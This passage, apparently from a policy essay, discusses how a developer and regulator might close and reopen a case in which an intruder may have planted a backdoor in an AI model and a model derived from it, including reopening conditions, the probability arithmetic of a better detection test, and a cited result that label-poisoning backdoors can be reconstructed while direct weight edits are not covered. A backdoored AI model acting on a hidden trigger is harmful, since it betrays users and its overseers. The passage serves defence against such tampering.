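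- told customers which code to review, and kept exact copies of both models.

The closing statement would give the chance of tampering as about 5%. Model B does not double that figure, because it would have inherited any backdoor from Model A. The regulator then has nothing to do unless one of the listed conditions occurs:

- A hash or backup from before the intrusion turns up and doesn't match.
- Either model, or one that learned from them, does something that nobody can explain.
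- Police identify the intruder, or another developer finds that the same intruder altered a model.
- The developer wants to lift a restriction or postpone the retirement date.
- A much better test becomes available.

"Much better" needs a number, or the developer and the regulator will argue about every new tool. Suppose a test catches 90% of backdoors planted by writing directly to the weights, doesn't tend to miss the same ones as the first test, and wrongly flags 5% of clean models. A clean result would lower the probability of tampering from 4.5% to about 0.5%, which might justify lifting some restrictions. A flag would raise it to about 46%, and the developer should then withdraw both models.

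An unexplained action may also help investigators. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that if an attacker planted a backdoor only through the labels on poisoned training examples, a defender can reconstruct the rule that triggers it. The defender needs the weights and no more labelled examples than the attacker used. But the proof does not cover an attacker who changes the weights directly, as the intruder in the nine-day case could have done.

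The list of conditions gets shorter over time. Once the developer has retired both models and every later model that learned from them, nobody can use a backdoor in them through the developer's service. Only past harm is left to discover, mainly in code that customers still run. The developer can keep the two copies and the closing statement for as long as that code is likely to stay in use. It never has to add a new model to the case if that model was built without anything from A or B.
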